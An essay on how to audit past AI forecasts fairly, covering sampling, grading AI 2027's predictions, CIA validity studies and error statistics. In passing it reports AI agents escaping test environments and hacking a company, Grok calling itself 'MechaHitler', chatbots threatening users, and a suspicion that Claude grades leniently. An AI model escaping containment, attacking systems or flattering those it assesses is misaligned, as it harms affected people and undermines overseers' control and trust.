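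Counting a survey as a single prediction can hide the range of answers in it. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 survey that asked computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on Sotala's behalf, gives the 63 answers: none chose five years, one chose ten, 16 chose 20, 20 chose 50 and 26 chose more than 50. Only 17 of the 63, or 27%, expected it within 20 years. The original database had counted the whole survey as one of its 12 predictions from before 1980.

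Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the poll to question early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The poll can't rule out wild optimism in the 1950s, because by 1972 the researchers had seen more than 15 years of slow progress. But it is evidence against the idea that they kept predicting, year after year, that human-level AI was 20 years away. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, respondents also split roughly evenly over whether an AI "takeover" was a negligible or a substantial risk, so published warnings may understate how common that worry was.

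In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser examined the cleaned database for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was investigating the risks of AI, to learn whether past hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. About 70% of the predictions came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser (2016) warned that this might be a "heavily biased sample", because the collectors had probably gathered what was easy for them to find, and collectors with other contacts might have found quite different predictions.

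He also checked famous quotations against their sources. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, but the quotation still appears under his name in Keenable's list of six.

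Muehlhauser found that past AI hype was less extreme than its reputation, which suited a foundation that was considering whether to take AI risk seriously. But he quoted the passages at length, so sceptics can check his reading, and he did not deny that some early researchers had been far too optimistic.

### Asking an AI model to judge old warnings

Ten years later Muehlhauser tried a much quicker method. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of closed test environments and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. This reminded him of predictions made since the 2000s by people worried about AI, so he asked Anthropic's Claude models to judge how prescient four early documents seemed: a paper Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives he expected advanced AI to have, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a conversation from 2013.

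Muehlhauser concluded that Yudkowsky's paper and Bostrom's book mostly described the problem correctly but were mostly wrong about what form the technology would take. Some of the AI drives Omohundro described had appeared, though in systems unlike those he expected. In the conversation, Yudkowsky came out as both the most wrong and the most prescient participant.

Muehlhauser told readers that he hadn't checked the assessments, and it would be unfair to judge an informal exercise as a finished audit. But sponsors are likely to copy it because it takes so little work, and the choice of documents limits what it can show. He looked for documents after an event that seemed to confirm the warnings. All four came from the circle whose foresight was in question, so they couldn't show whether its critics had predicted better or worse. Documents also tend to stay well known partly because they have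 aged well. Muehlhauser had taken part in the 2013 conversation himself, as had Dario Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude.

The prompts also affected the choice of predictions. Muehlhauser asked how "accurate or prescient" each document seemed and which claims were most clearly false or badly calibrated. These questions were reasonable, but a book contains hundreds of claims. The model had to select which ones to weigh, with the outcomes already available to it. This selection was in effect a second sample within the first, drawn by an unwritten rule. A sponsor could shift the result by asking only which dangers the author exaggerated, or only which ones the author missed.

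AI judges may also be too lenient. In *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a discussion from 2024, someone who had seen Claude's favourable assessment of Marcus's predictions suspected that Claude "likes saying nice things about people". Newer models may behave differently. An auditor can test a model for leniency by removing the authors' names from the predictions or by adding some predictions that are known to have failed.

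An auditor who extracts every testable claim before grading any, as davegoldblatt did with Marcus's posts, leaves the model much less freedom to choose which claims to grade. The auditor should also include documents by critics from the same years, run several differently worded prompts, and tell readers if the verdict changes with the wording.

People who pick examples by hand face the same difficulty. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued from a few examples that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. One was Yudkowsky's youthful belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" at the time, but later regretted not explaining how he had found them. He had used the first ones that came to mind, and had written the piece to counter views he thought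 harmful.

One critic replied that such lists favour people who say little, since anyone who never makes a bold claim has no mistakes to list. Yudkowsky's errors are no less serious for that, but it is a good reason not to compare the number of misses between forecasters who make many predictions and those who make few.

### Predictions that never reach the list

Many predictions leave no public trace. AI companies forecast what their own models will do, and a company that shows an auditor only some of those forecasts has partly chosen which predictions can be graded. People who expect nothing dramatic also have less reason to write it down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will write about something else. A collector who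 reads all ten will conclude that everyone expects AI by 2050.

Other predictions disappear later, when their authors delete or reword them. The AI Forecast Ledger guards against this by linking to archived copies of its sources. An auditor who starts years later can search web archives, but these are incomplete, and deleted claims are more likely to have been embarrassing.

Warnings without a deadline are harder to grade. "AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon" can come true but can never strictly fail. *Situational awareness a two-year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on the future of AI, acknowledges that concrete claims are the easiest to grade, and that scorecards therefore neglect strategic claims that may matter more. Counting every unfulfilled undated warning as a false alarm imposes a deadline that the forecaster never set. If auditors leave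 such warnings out, they should at least list them and say how many there were.

Long-range predictions distort an audit even when they have dates. Suppose that in 2020, 50 people predicted that AI would gain some ability in 2025, another 50 predicted 2040, and the ability arrives in 2032. An auditor in 2026 can grade only the first 50 predictions, and finds that all of them were too early. By 2032 it is clear that the first group was seven years too early and the second was eight years too late. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes more generally that predictions that have already failed are disproportionately early ones with short deadlines.

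The bias can also run the other way. If someone says that AI won't do a task before 2040, an auditor in 2026 can show the claim is false if AI has already done the task, but can't confirm it until 2040. Grading such claims as soon as they fail, while leaving the rest pending, makes the doubters look less accurate than they are. It is fairer to grade only predictions whose deadlines have passed, even if the outcome was known earlier, and to report the rest separately.

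Even with that rule, an audit today will mostly grade short-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Auditors should therefore break down their results by how far ahead each forecast was made, because a finding about one-year forecasts gives little reason to raise or lower a forecast for 2040.

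### Drawing a fair sample

The auditor should use a complete set of predictions where one exists, such as every forecast that one institute published between two dates or every answer to a survey. The next best option is a collection compiled before the outcomes were known. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* gathers forecasts for 2026 and later from people with widely differing views, including Marcus and others who expect much faster progress than he does. Its compiler may have favoured some forecasts, but could not have selected them according to whether they came true.

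Otherwise the auditor has to build a list and draw from it at random. To reduce the bias that Muehlhauser found, people from different circles should search for predictions and record where they looked. The auditor then divides the list into groups (strata) and draws from each one. Useful divisions are the kind of author, the date, the subject (capability, speed or harm) and the direction of the claim (whether the author said that AI would or wouldn't do something). The auditor can't divide the list by the direction of the error, because nobody should have graded the predictions yet.

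Four kinds of author, three periods, three subjects and two directions make 72 strata, so drawing five predictions from each requires 360. Some strata will be nearly empty, and an auditor with a small budget will have to merge a few.

If the auditor draws equal numbers from groups of unequal size, the results also need weighting. Suppose the list holds 900 survey answers and 100 public claims, and the auditor draws 50 of each. If 10 of the sampled survey answers and 30 of the sampled public claims were too high, then 40% of the sample was too high. But the survey answers represent nine times as many forecasts, so the best estimate for the whole list is 20% of 900 plus 60% of 100, which is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. A sponsor who cares more about widely heard claims can reasonably want a different weighting, and the auditor can publish both figures.

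The auditor should also decide how to treat people who repeat themselves. Six statements by Musk are fair evidence about him, but they aren't independent opinions about AI.

The auditor should publish every exclusion with its reason. AI Impacts kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet of its spreadsheet, most of them with explanations, so a critic can put them back and see whether the result changes. Random drawing protects only against bias in choosing from the list. It can't include cautious forecasts that the searchers never found, so the report's headline should limit its claim to the list ("of the public claims we found") rather than claim to cover everyone who made predictions about AI.

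## Deciding what was predicted and whether it happened

Once an auditor has a sample of predictions, someone has to decide what each one meant and whether it came true. The best-documented recent attempt to do this concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of very rapid progress published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted their claims to be easy to check. They have since graded them several times and published the grades in a spreadsheet, and outsiders have made their own scorecards.

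Many of the scenario's predictions are numbers, but some are descriptions, such as the prediction that by late 2026 the "mainstream narrative" about AI will have shifted away from "maybe the hype will blow over" and towards "guess this is the next big thing". Most people would have an opinion on whether that has happened, and an auditor could easily end up grading the prediction by the sponsor's opinion.

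### The original wording

The auditor should begin with the exact words, footnotes included, from a copy archived when the prediction appeared. On 22 November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its forecasters' single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The note is dated and labelled, so it is not misleading, but it matters for grading because forecasters whose median dates are later than their scenario's expect events to happen later than the scenario shows.

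An auditor needs to say which prediction is under examination, because a scenario, a statistical model and an author's own forecast can give different dates. In AI 2027, a scenario produced by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027. The authors' statistical model gave December 2028. Eli Lifland, who helped write both, recalled in an August 2026 update by the project that his personal median had been 2030. If that AI arrives in 2029, an auditor could report that the scenario was two years too early, that the model was slightly too early or that Lifland was slightly too late.

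Sometimes the published prediction isn't the one its authors meant to make. For example, the AI 2027 scenario's graph of the coding "time horizon" contained an error. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI models complete 80% of the time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported that progress in 2025 went at 0.66 times the pace in the published graph and 1.04 times the pace they had intended to predict.

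A sponsor who thinks the scenario was alarmist will prefer 0.66, and one who thinks it was prescient will prefer 1.04. The main grade should come from the published graph, because that is what readers saw and could rely on. The intended trajectory is a fair test of the model behind the graph, but it also depends on the authors' judgment in picking a "central" path from the many that reached the milestone in March 2027.

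### A version that can fail

AI 2027's claim about the mainstream narrative can't be shown false as worded, because anyone can find one newspaper that still expects the hype to blow over and another that doesn't. The prediction market Manifold nevertheless included the claim in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* and defined it by quoting the scenario. Traders at one point gave it a 65% chance. That figure reflects their uncertainty about both what would happen and how the person who wrote the question would interpret the sentence.

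The State of AI Report requires a prediction to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. An auditor could apply that rule here by drawing 200 articles at random from five named newspapers in the last quarter of 2026. The claim would count as true if fewer than 20% of the articles treat a collapse of interest in AI as likely. Another auditor might choose television instead of newspapers, or a threshold of 40%, so whoever makes these choices should not know how the count would come out.

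A precise version of a prediction can also fail to test what people are arguing about. *2025 in AI predictions* records a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined this as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does. The prediction was easy to grade as false, but few people define general intelligence that way. Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human is much closer to what people argue about, but *2025 in AI predictions* could only call it mostly false because AI's abilities are so uneven.

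Graders often judge a badly worded prediction by its spirit. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster looks back at a prediction about AI writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or computer science journal might publish. AI agents had since settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams and work more autonomously. They later saw the increased autonomy but little use of Slack or Teams, and judged the prediction correct in spirit.

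Both verdicts seem reasonable, and the first went against the forecaster. Still, forecasters know best what they meant and also have the most to gain from a generous reading. An auditor can grade the literal wording first, then ask someone other than the forecaster to grade the intended meaning separately.

Footnotes can settle some of these arguments. The AI 2027 scenario predicted no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened users or told them to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users provoked, so it was fair to apply that exclusion when grading the prediction. But *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that users had provoked only part of Grok's behaviour, and leaves the incident as a possible counterexample.

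### The evidence

The AI Futures Project chose a survey to measure how prominent AI was in people's minds, and by August 2026 the survey showed no progress. The group called this its biggest predictive error, but also wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI did seem much more prominent than a year before.

Forecasters may well be right to question a survey that contradicts their prediction, but they seldom question a measure that has moved the way they predicted. An auditor who replaces only the measures that contradict a forecast will therefore push the grades towards it. The auditor should choose the evidence for grading each prediction, and a substitute in case that evidence becomes unavailable, before looking at either.

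When a result is close, the choice of test and unit can affect the verdict. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's August predictions had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". A reader then pointed out that the scenario referred to OSWorld, a test of computer use, while the post had relied on its successor. The post's author disclosed this but considered the two interchangeable. The delay also looks larger as a proportion of the predicted time. August was four months after publication, so a delay of one month meant that progress took 25% longer than predicted. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed 20 months ahead would come five months late.

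Lifland and Kokotajlo used weaker evidence to judge a prediction that AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. They called it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into a stricter safety category. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection, and that the underlying studies mostly tested help for novices. The objection is sound, because a company can tighten its precautions without knowing whether the danger is real.

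New evidence can also change the starting point of a forecast. The authors had predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, then learned from a later study that the speed-up in early 2025 had been smaller than they thought. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast and predicts 1.5 by the end of the year, but the true figures are 1.1 and 1.3. The forecaster got the increase right but the level wrong both times. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted the lower speed-up as progress well behind pace, which one of them later called "arguably" too harsh on the scenario. An auditor can avoid this dispute by grading the level and the change separately.

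### From evidence to a grade

The authors expressed most of their grades as a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. They had predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so by simple division the pace was about 0.19. The miss sounds less serious if described only by the final score, which was 10.5 points below the forecast.

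| What the authors compared | Pace relative to the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2025 predictions, averaged by category | 58–66%, or "roughly 65%" |
| 2025 predictions, mean of 15 individual predictions | 75% |
| 2025 predictions, median of 15 individual predictions | 84% |
| Coding time horizon against the published graph | 66% |
| Coding time horizon against the intended trajectory | 104% |
| Preliminary update, July 2026 | about 75% |
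| Full update, August 2026 | 70–90% |

The first three rows use the same predictions and outcomes but differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven progressed exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, progressed at half pace. Averaging the 15 predictions would give 73%, while averaging the five categories would give 60%.

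The authors preferred to average by category because they considered computing power less informative than what AI could do with it. That is a good reason, and the method gave them a lower score than the alternative, which was 84%. If they had wanted their warnings of rapid progress to look prescient, they would more likely have chosen the higher score.

Their later changes are harder to judge. For the August 2026 update, they dropped the mid-2025 predictions about benchmarks and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. This removed SWE-bench, one of their clearest misses, but also predictions that had mostly gone well. They wanted to know how fast AI was moving now, so old milestones were less useful to them. A retrospective audit has a different purpose, so it should keep the grade each prediction earned at its own deadline and report the current pace separately.

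The assessment had changed again by November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models to calculate that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. That put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. The calculation is uncertain because METR's estimate has a wide margin of error. If it is roughly right, a sponsor could have ordered an audit in February and been told that this contribution was running late, then ordered another in November and been told that it was early.

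*AI 2027 Tracker*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026 by an outsider who works on AI adoption in Hamburg, uses a different scale. It divides the scenario into 53 predictions and lists 14 as confirmed, three as ahead, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. It counts the first three groups as on schedule or better, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. From the same grades, a critic could report 26% by counting only the confirmed predictions, and an admirer could report 87% (27 of 31) by leaving out the emerging and untestable ones.

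The tracker's author also concedes that most of the capability predictions are running behind. Only four predictions are marked "behind", so either few of the listed predictions are about capability or some late ones are marked "emerging". The author openly hopes to create a sense of urgency about AI safety, but the tracker has a safeguard that many neutral scorekeepers lack. Each prediction has a page that lists the evidence on both sides and what would change the prediction's status. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves each change.

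The tracker counts predictions, while the authors measured speed, so the tracker's 51% doesn't confirm the authors' 65%. The two figures also aren't independent, because the tracker uses the authors' grades as one of its reference points.

### The CIA's validity studies

From 1955 to about 1962, American intelligence agencies produced nearly 150 "validity studies", which assessed how well the predictions in National Intelligence Estimates had held up, usually six months to a year after publication. Agencies that had contributed to an estimate wrote critiques of it, and the Board of National Estimates, the CIA body responsible for the estimates, combined the critiques, so the forecasters were mostly grading their own work.

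The studies gave roughly three verdicts: the judgments were valid, they were flawed, or it was too early to tell. Most were a page or two long and gave no percentages. The declassified files contain no known common standard for telling a valid judgment from a flawed one.

Most estimates passed. Many probably deserved to, but the method also made passing easy because graders could decide afterwards which errors counted. For instance, the study of an estimate on Soviet science noted specific developments that the estimate had missed, then said that intelligence did not expect to predict such things and that missing them "in no way affected the validity of the main estimates".

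Graders judged some predictions too soon. In July 1959, one study found that an estimate on China still looked valid, except that its predictions of economic growth through 1962 "seem clearly to have been too conservative". China was then in the Great Leap Forward and reporting greatly inflated output. Famine and a deep economic slump followed, so the estimate had very probably predicted too much growth. The graders got the direction of the error wrong because they trusted false data and didn't wait for the forecast period to end.

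The agencies spent more effort on explaining their mistakes than on anything else. The 1958 study of estimates on the Soviet Union found that the great majority of the hundreds of judgments were sound, but it also described three "truly serious" errors, including the failure to foresee how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death. It traced the worst errors to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. A simple success rate would have hidden this problem, because a forecaster who always expects things to stay the same is usually right but misses the changes that matter most.

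In at least one case, a validity study judged an estimate too harshly. In 1956 the agencies estimated a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within 12 months. No settlement came, and the study called the estimate "incorrect", although a single outcome can't refute a forecast so close to even.

The studies seem to have stopped in 1962, and no memo giving the reasons has been declassified. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, later wrote that he and his colleagues were "dismayed at our failure to do a more convincing job" and relieved when the effort petered out. In another attempt in the 1970s, officials kept a running score of political forecasts for a year and called the result futile because half the events were never resolved. In many of the remaining cases, the predicted event happened but not quite as described.

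### Smith's case against keeping score

Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy for many years, wrote the 1958 study of the Soviet estimates and came away doubting that anyone could audit them properly. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a 1969 article for the CIA's journal, he argued that a complete statistical audit of the estimates was impossible and would not be a fair test of them anyway.

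His first objection was to the volume of work, as he put the number of judgments in the estimates at 25,000 or more. But an auditor doesn't have to check them all. A random sample of 400 would give a success rate within about five percentage points of the true one 95% of the time.

He also thought most of the judgments were too easy. Even if 95% proved right, he wrote, the score would mean no more than a professional baseball team's batting average against amateurs. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the same problem in one of their own predictions, about how companies write rules for their models' behaviour, which was already true when they published it. An auditor can account for easy questions by grading a simple baseline on the same set, such as always predicting "no change". If the baseline is right 90% of the time and the analysts are right 95% of the time, the analysts make half as many errors.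 If the baseline also scores 95%, the analysts' record shows no skill.

In the estimates, "probably" was supposed to mean a chance of about 60% or 65%, and Smith asked how anyone could score such a judgment when the event didn't happen. An auditor can collect 100 such judgments and see whether about 60 to 65 of them came true. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes made a similar tally of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts separated likely from unlikely events very well and were, if anything, less confident than their record justified. The study is strong evidence that such a tally is possible and worth making.

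Two of Smith's objections hold up better. One is that many judgments can't be checked, because the facts stay hidden or because the judgments depend on a condition that is never met. An auditor can only count these and leave them ungraded. The other is that a paper's message depends on its tone and emphasis as well as its separate statements. A September 1962 estimate discussed at length whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. By Smith's account, it never said outright that this was improbable, but it left readers sure that it was. Grading it sentence by sentence would miss its most important error. An auditor can ask several people who have read only the document what they would have expected to happen, and grade their answers separately.

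Smith argued against a tally but then made a small one in response to a senator who had accused the agencies of repeatedly underestimating Soviet weapons. He listed seven kinds of weapon that he thought most people would agree were important, and concluded that no important new one had appeared in 15 or 20 years without a forecast.

The conclusion depends on his rule, which required only that a forecast exist. If the rule had also required the right date, the agencies' record would look worse. They expected jet medium bombers in 1952, but these appeared in 1954. They expected a missile-defence system between 1963 and 1966, but Moscow's began operating in 1968. They expected intercontinental missiles in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and the first appeared in 1960. In October 1953 they said the Soviet Union could develop a surface-to-air missile by 1955, but the first ones entered service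 in 1953, possibly before the forecast. The list also includes only weapons that appeared, so it cannot reveal false alarms.

Smith admitted that his criterion was not quite objective and that he was probably biased. His tally was a reasonably good answer to the senator's charge about misses. It also shows how a capable and candid person can choose a criterion that his own side meets.

### The same data in different hands

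Hiring better analysts may not solve these problems, because analysts can reach different results from the same data even when nobody gives them a reason to cheat. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave the same records to 29 teams, 61 researchers in all, and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for light-skinned players, with a median of 1.31.

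The teams used different statistical methods and controlled for different factors, such as a player's position, and most of these choices were defensible. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread in results. This is reassuring about bias but worrying for audits with a single auditor, because one honest team could have reported almost any of these results.

Researchers' beliefs did matter in another experiment of this kind. Borjas and Breznau, in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), studied 71 teams that had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy before starting. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects on support for welfare than teams that opposed it, largely because they designed their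 analyses differently.

The two studies don't contradict each other, since many researchers have a long-standing position on immigration but few have one on red cards. Audits of AI warnings are probably more like the immigration study, because people who know enough to grade the predictions have usually taken a side. Graders also have more freedom than the teams in these studies did, because they help decide what the question means.

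### Graders with opposite expectations

The obvious safeguard is to have two graders work separately on the same list, one who expects overprediction and one who expects underprediction. Suppose they grade 200 predictions as "too high" or "not too high". They agree that 70 are too high and 90 are not, and they disagree on the other 40. Of those 40, the grader who expected overprediction calls 35 too high, and the other grader calls five too high.

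The graders should jointly report that between 35% and 55% of the predictions were too high, depending on how the disputes are settled. Readers would then know that a headline of "most predictions were too high" rests on the disputed cases. If the range had been 60% to 70%, the same headline would hold whichever grader was right, so it could not have come from favouring the grader who agreed with the sponsor.

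The graders should also say how often they agreed. Here they agreed on 160 of 200, or 80%, but some of that would happen by chance. The first grader calls 52.5% of the predictions too high and the second 37.5%, so if they graded at random at those rates, they would agree about 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement:

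(0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.61.

The direction of the disputes is as informative as their number. If two graders were careless but had no leaning, each would grade the predictions more generously than the other in about half of the 40 disputes. A split of 35 to 5 suggests that their expectations are deciding the doubtful cases.

Hiding forecasters' names from graders removes another source of bias. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers an economics paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. Judging a paper's quality leaves more room for opinion than checking a benchmark score, so names probably have less effect on the grading of numerical AI predictions. The effect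 could be just as large when graders judge whether a forecast was right in spirit. Graders will still recognise some famous predictions, and the auditor can ask them to say which.

The auditor also needs a grade of "undecidable", separate from "not yet due". Without it, graders will mark vague claims "true" or "false", usually according to what they already think. But the sponsor can abuse this grade by using it for every unwelcome result. Graders can guard against this by deciding from the wording alone, before they see any evidence, whether a claim is clear enough to grade. They can still mark a claim undecidable later if the facts prove unobtainable, giving a reason each time. If 40 of 100 predictions came true, 30 failed and 30 were undecidable, the auditor should report the success rate as a range from 40% to 70%.

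A third person, acceptable to both graders, can settle the remaining disputes after reading their reasons without knowing who wrote which. That person's decisions should appear next to the original grades, not replace them. Critics will reopen some cases after publication, and the auditor can prepare by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational awareness a two-year scorecard* does.

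Nobody seems to have tested these safeguards together on AI predictions. They would roughly double the cost of grading, and a sponsor with little money might do better to have two people grade 100 predictions than one person grade 200. The claim about the mainstream narrative would probably still be undecidable as originally worded, while the newspaper version could get a clear grade. The auditor would then have to state that the grade applies only to the newspaper version, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors never wrote.

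## Testing whether forecasts erred in one direction

After the grading, the auditor can check whether the predictions as a group were too high or too low. A simple count of the misses on each side treats a miss of one point the same as a miss of 50, and it can't show whether the forecasts were biased or just unlucky. Statisticians and economists have better methods, but the auditor still has to make choices that can change the answer.

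### The average error

The simplest measure is the mean signed error. For n forecasts, it is

mean signed error = sum of (forecast − outcome) / n.

The auditor first has to score every question so that a higher number means more progress. On some language tests a lower score is better, so a forecast that was too high expected too little progress. After this adjustment, a positive result means the forecasts overpredicted progress and a negative one means they underpredicted it.

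The website AI Digest's survey of 421 people, described earlier, has enough published detail to try this. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
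| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | +1.4 points |

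The mean signed error on the four tests is −6.6 points, so respondents expected too little progress on average. But the errors vary so much that a 95% confidence interval runs from −26 to +13, even assuming the four questions are independent. Without Cybench, the mean error is −2.1 points.

Some of the Cybench error may have come from the survey itself. Respondents read that the best score so far was 35%, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. The revenue question also gave an old starting figure. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the true figure would have produced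 only $19.2 billion, so most of that error remains after the correction.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath is misleading in another way. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% when earlier models had scored 2%. Binksmith and colleagues report that this result already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. The early forecasts were therefore much too low, and the overall median of 40% looks right only because it includes people who answered later and knew more. An auditor should group forecasts by the date people made them.

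The auditor can't average errors measured in points with errors measured in dollars. The auditor could instead divide each predicted change by the actual change, but then public concern would dominate the average, since respondents predicted a rise at least six times as large as the real one. It is safer to report the quantities separately or use a method that doesn't depend on units.

### Probabilities and the missing sign

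As shown earlier, the Brier score hides the direction of errors because it squares them. When a forecaster gives every event the same probability p and a share q of them happen,

Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The Brier score squares each forecast's error, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. To find out, the auditor can subtract the share of events that happened from the average forecast probability. If half the events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 70% chance gets +20 percentage points and one who gave each a 30% chance gets −20, although both have a Brier score of 0.29.

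However, a few events can't show much about whether forecasts erred in one direction. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, and a 65% chance that it would raise the rating for autonomy. Both ratings went up. Two independent events with those probabilities would both happen 39% of the time, so this result is no sign of underprediction.

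A sponsor who wants to say that people underestimated the danger depends heavily on a third event, whose resolution is disputed. The event was a "high" rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers under OpenAI's rating system, and the median respondent gave it a 30% chance. Epoch AI counted it as having happened, which makes the evidence look stronger, because all three events would have happened only 12% of the time if the forecasts were right. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved, because OpenAI had replaced the rating system it referred to.

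### Moving the forecasts earlier and later

The Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts erred in one direction, but comparing how many events occurred with how many the forecasts implied can. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing good Python code. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks by February 2023, while the forecasts implied about nine.

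Levermore then recalculated the Brier score as if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and again as if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. If the forecast dates had been too late or too early overall, shifting them the other way should have improved the score, but both shifts made it worse.

AI Impacts published this analysis in two versions with the same date and slightly different scores:

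| Forecasts | Version on the main site | Version on the blog |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.27 or 0.26 |
| Shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Where a cell has two figures, one is from the summary and the other is from the main text. In the Levermore version on the blog, the summary and the main text swap the figures for "later" and "sooner", so readers can't tell from it which change hurt the forecasts more. The original forecasts still perform best in both versions.

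The result is fragile. Levermore rounded every probability to 10%, 50% or 90%, using the last of these levels that the forecast had reached after 5.5 years. Applying that rule to the published list of tasks reproduces the 0.21 for the original forecasts, but gives only 0.24 for the later forecasts and 0.25 for the sooner ones. One of the tasks was getting high marks for a high-school essay, which Levermore thought AI could not yet do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* credits ChatGPT with writing such essays in late 2022. If that task counts as done, the scores become 0.24 for the original forecasts, 0.27 for the later ones and 0.25 for the sooner ones. The original forecasts are still the best, but they beat the sooner ones by less than 0.02. Levermore acknowledged this kind of doubt and thought that the true number of completed tasks could be anywhere from seven to 15.

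A good overall score can also come from errors that cancel out. Levermore's impression was that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks made the score much worse, so the researchers knew something about which tasks AI would be able to do first.

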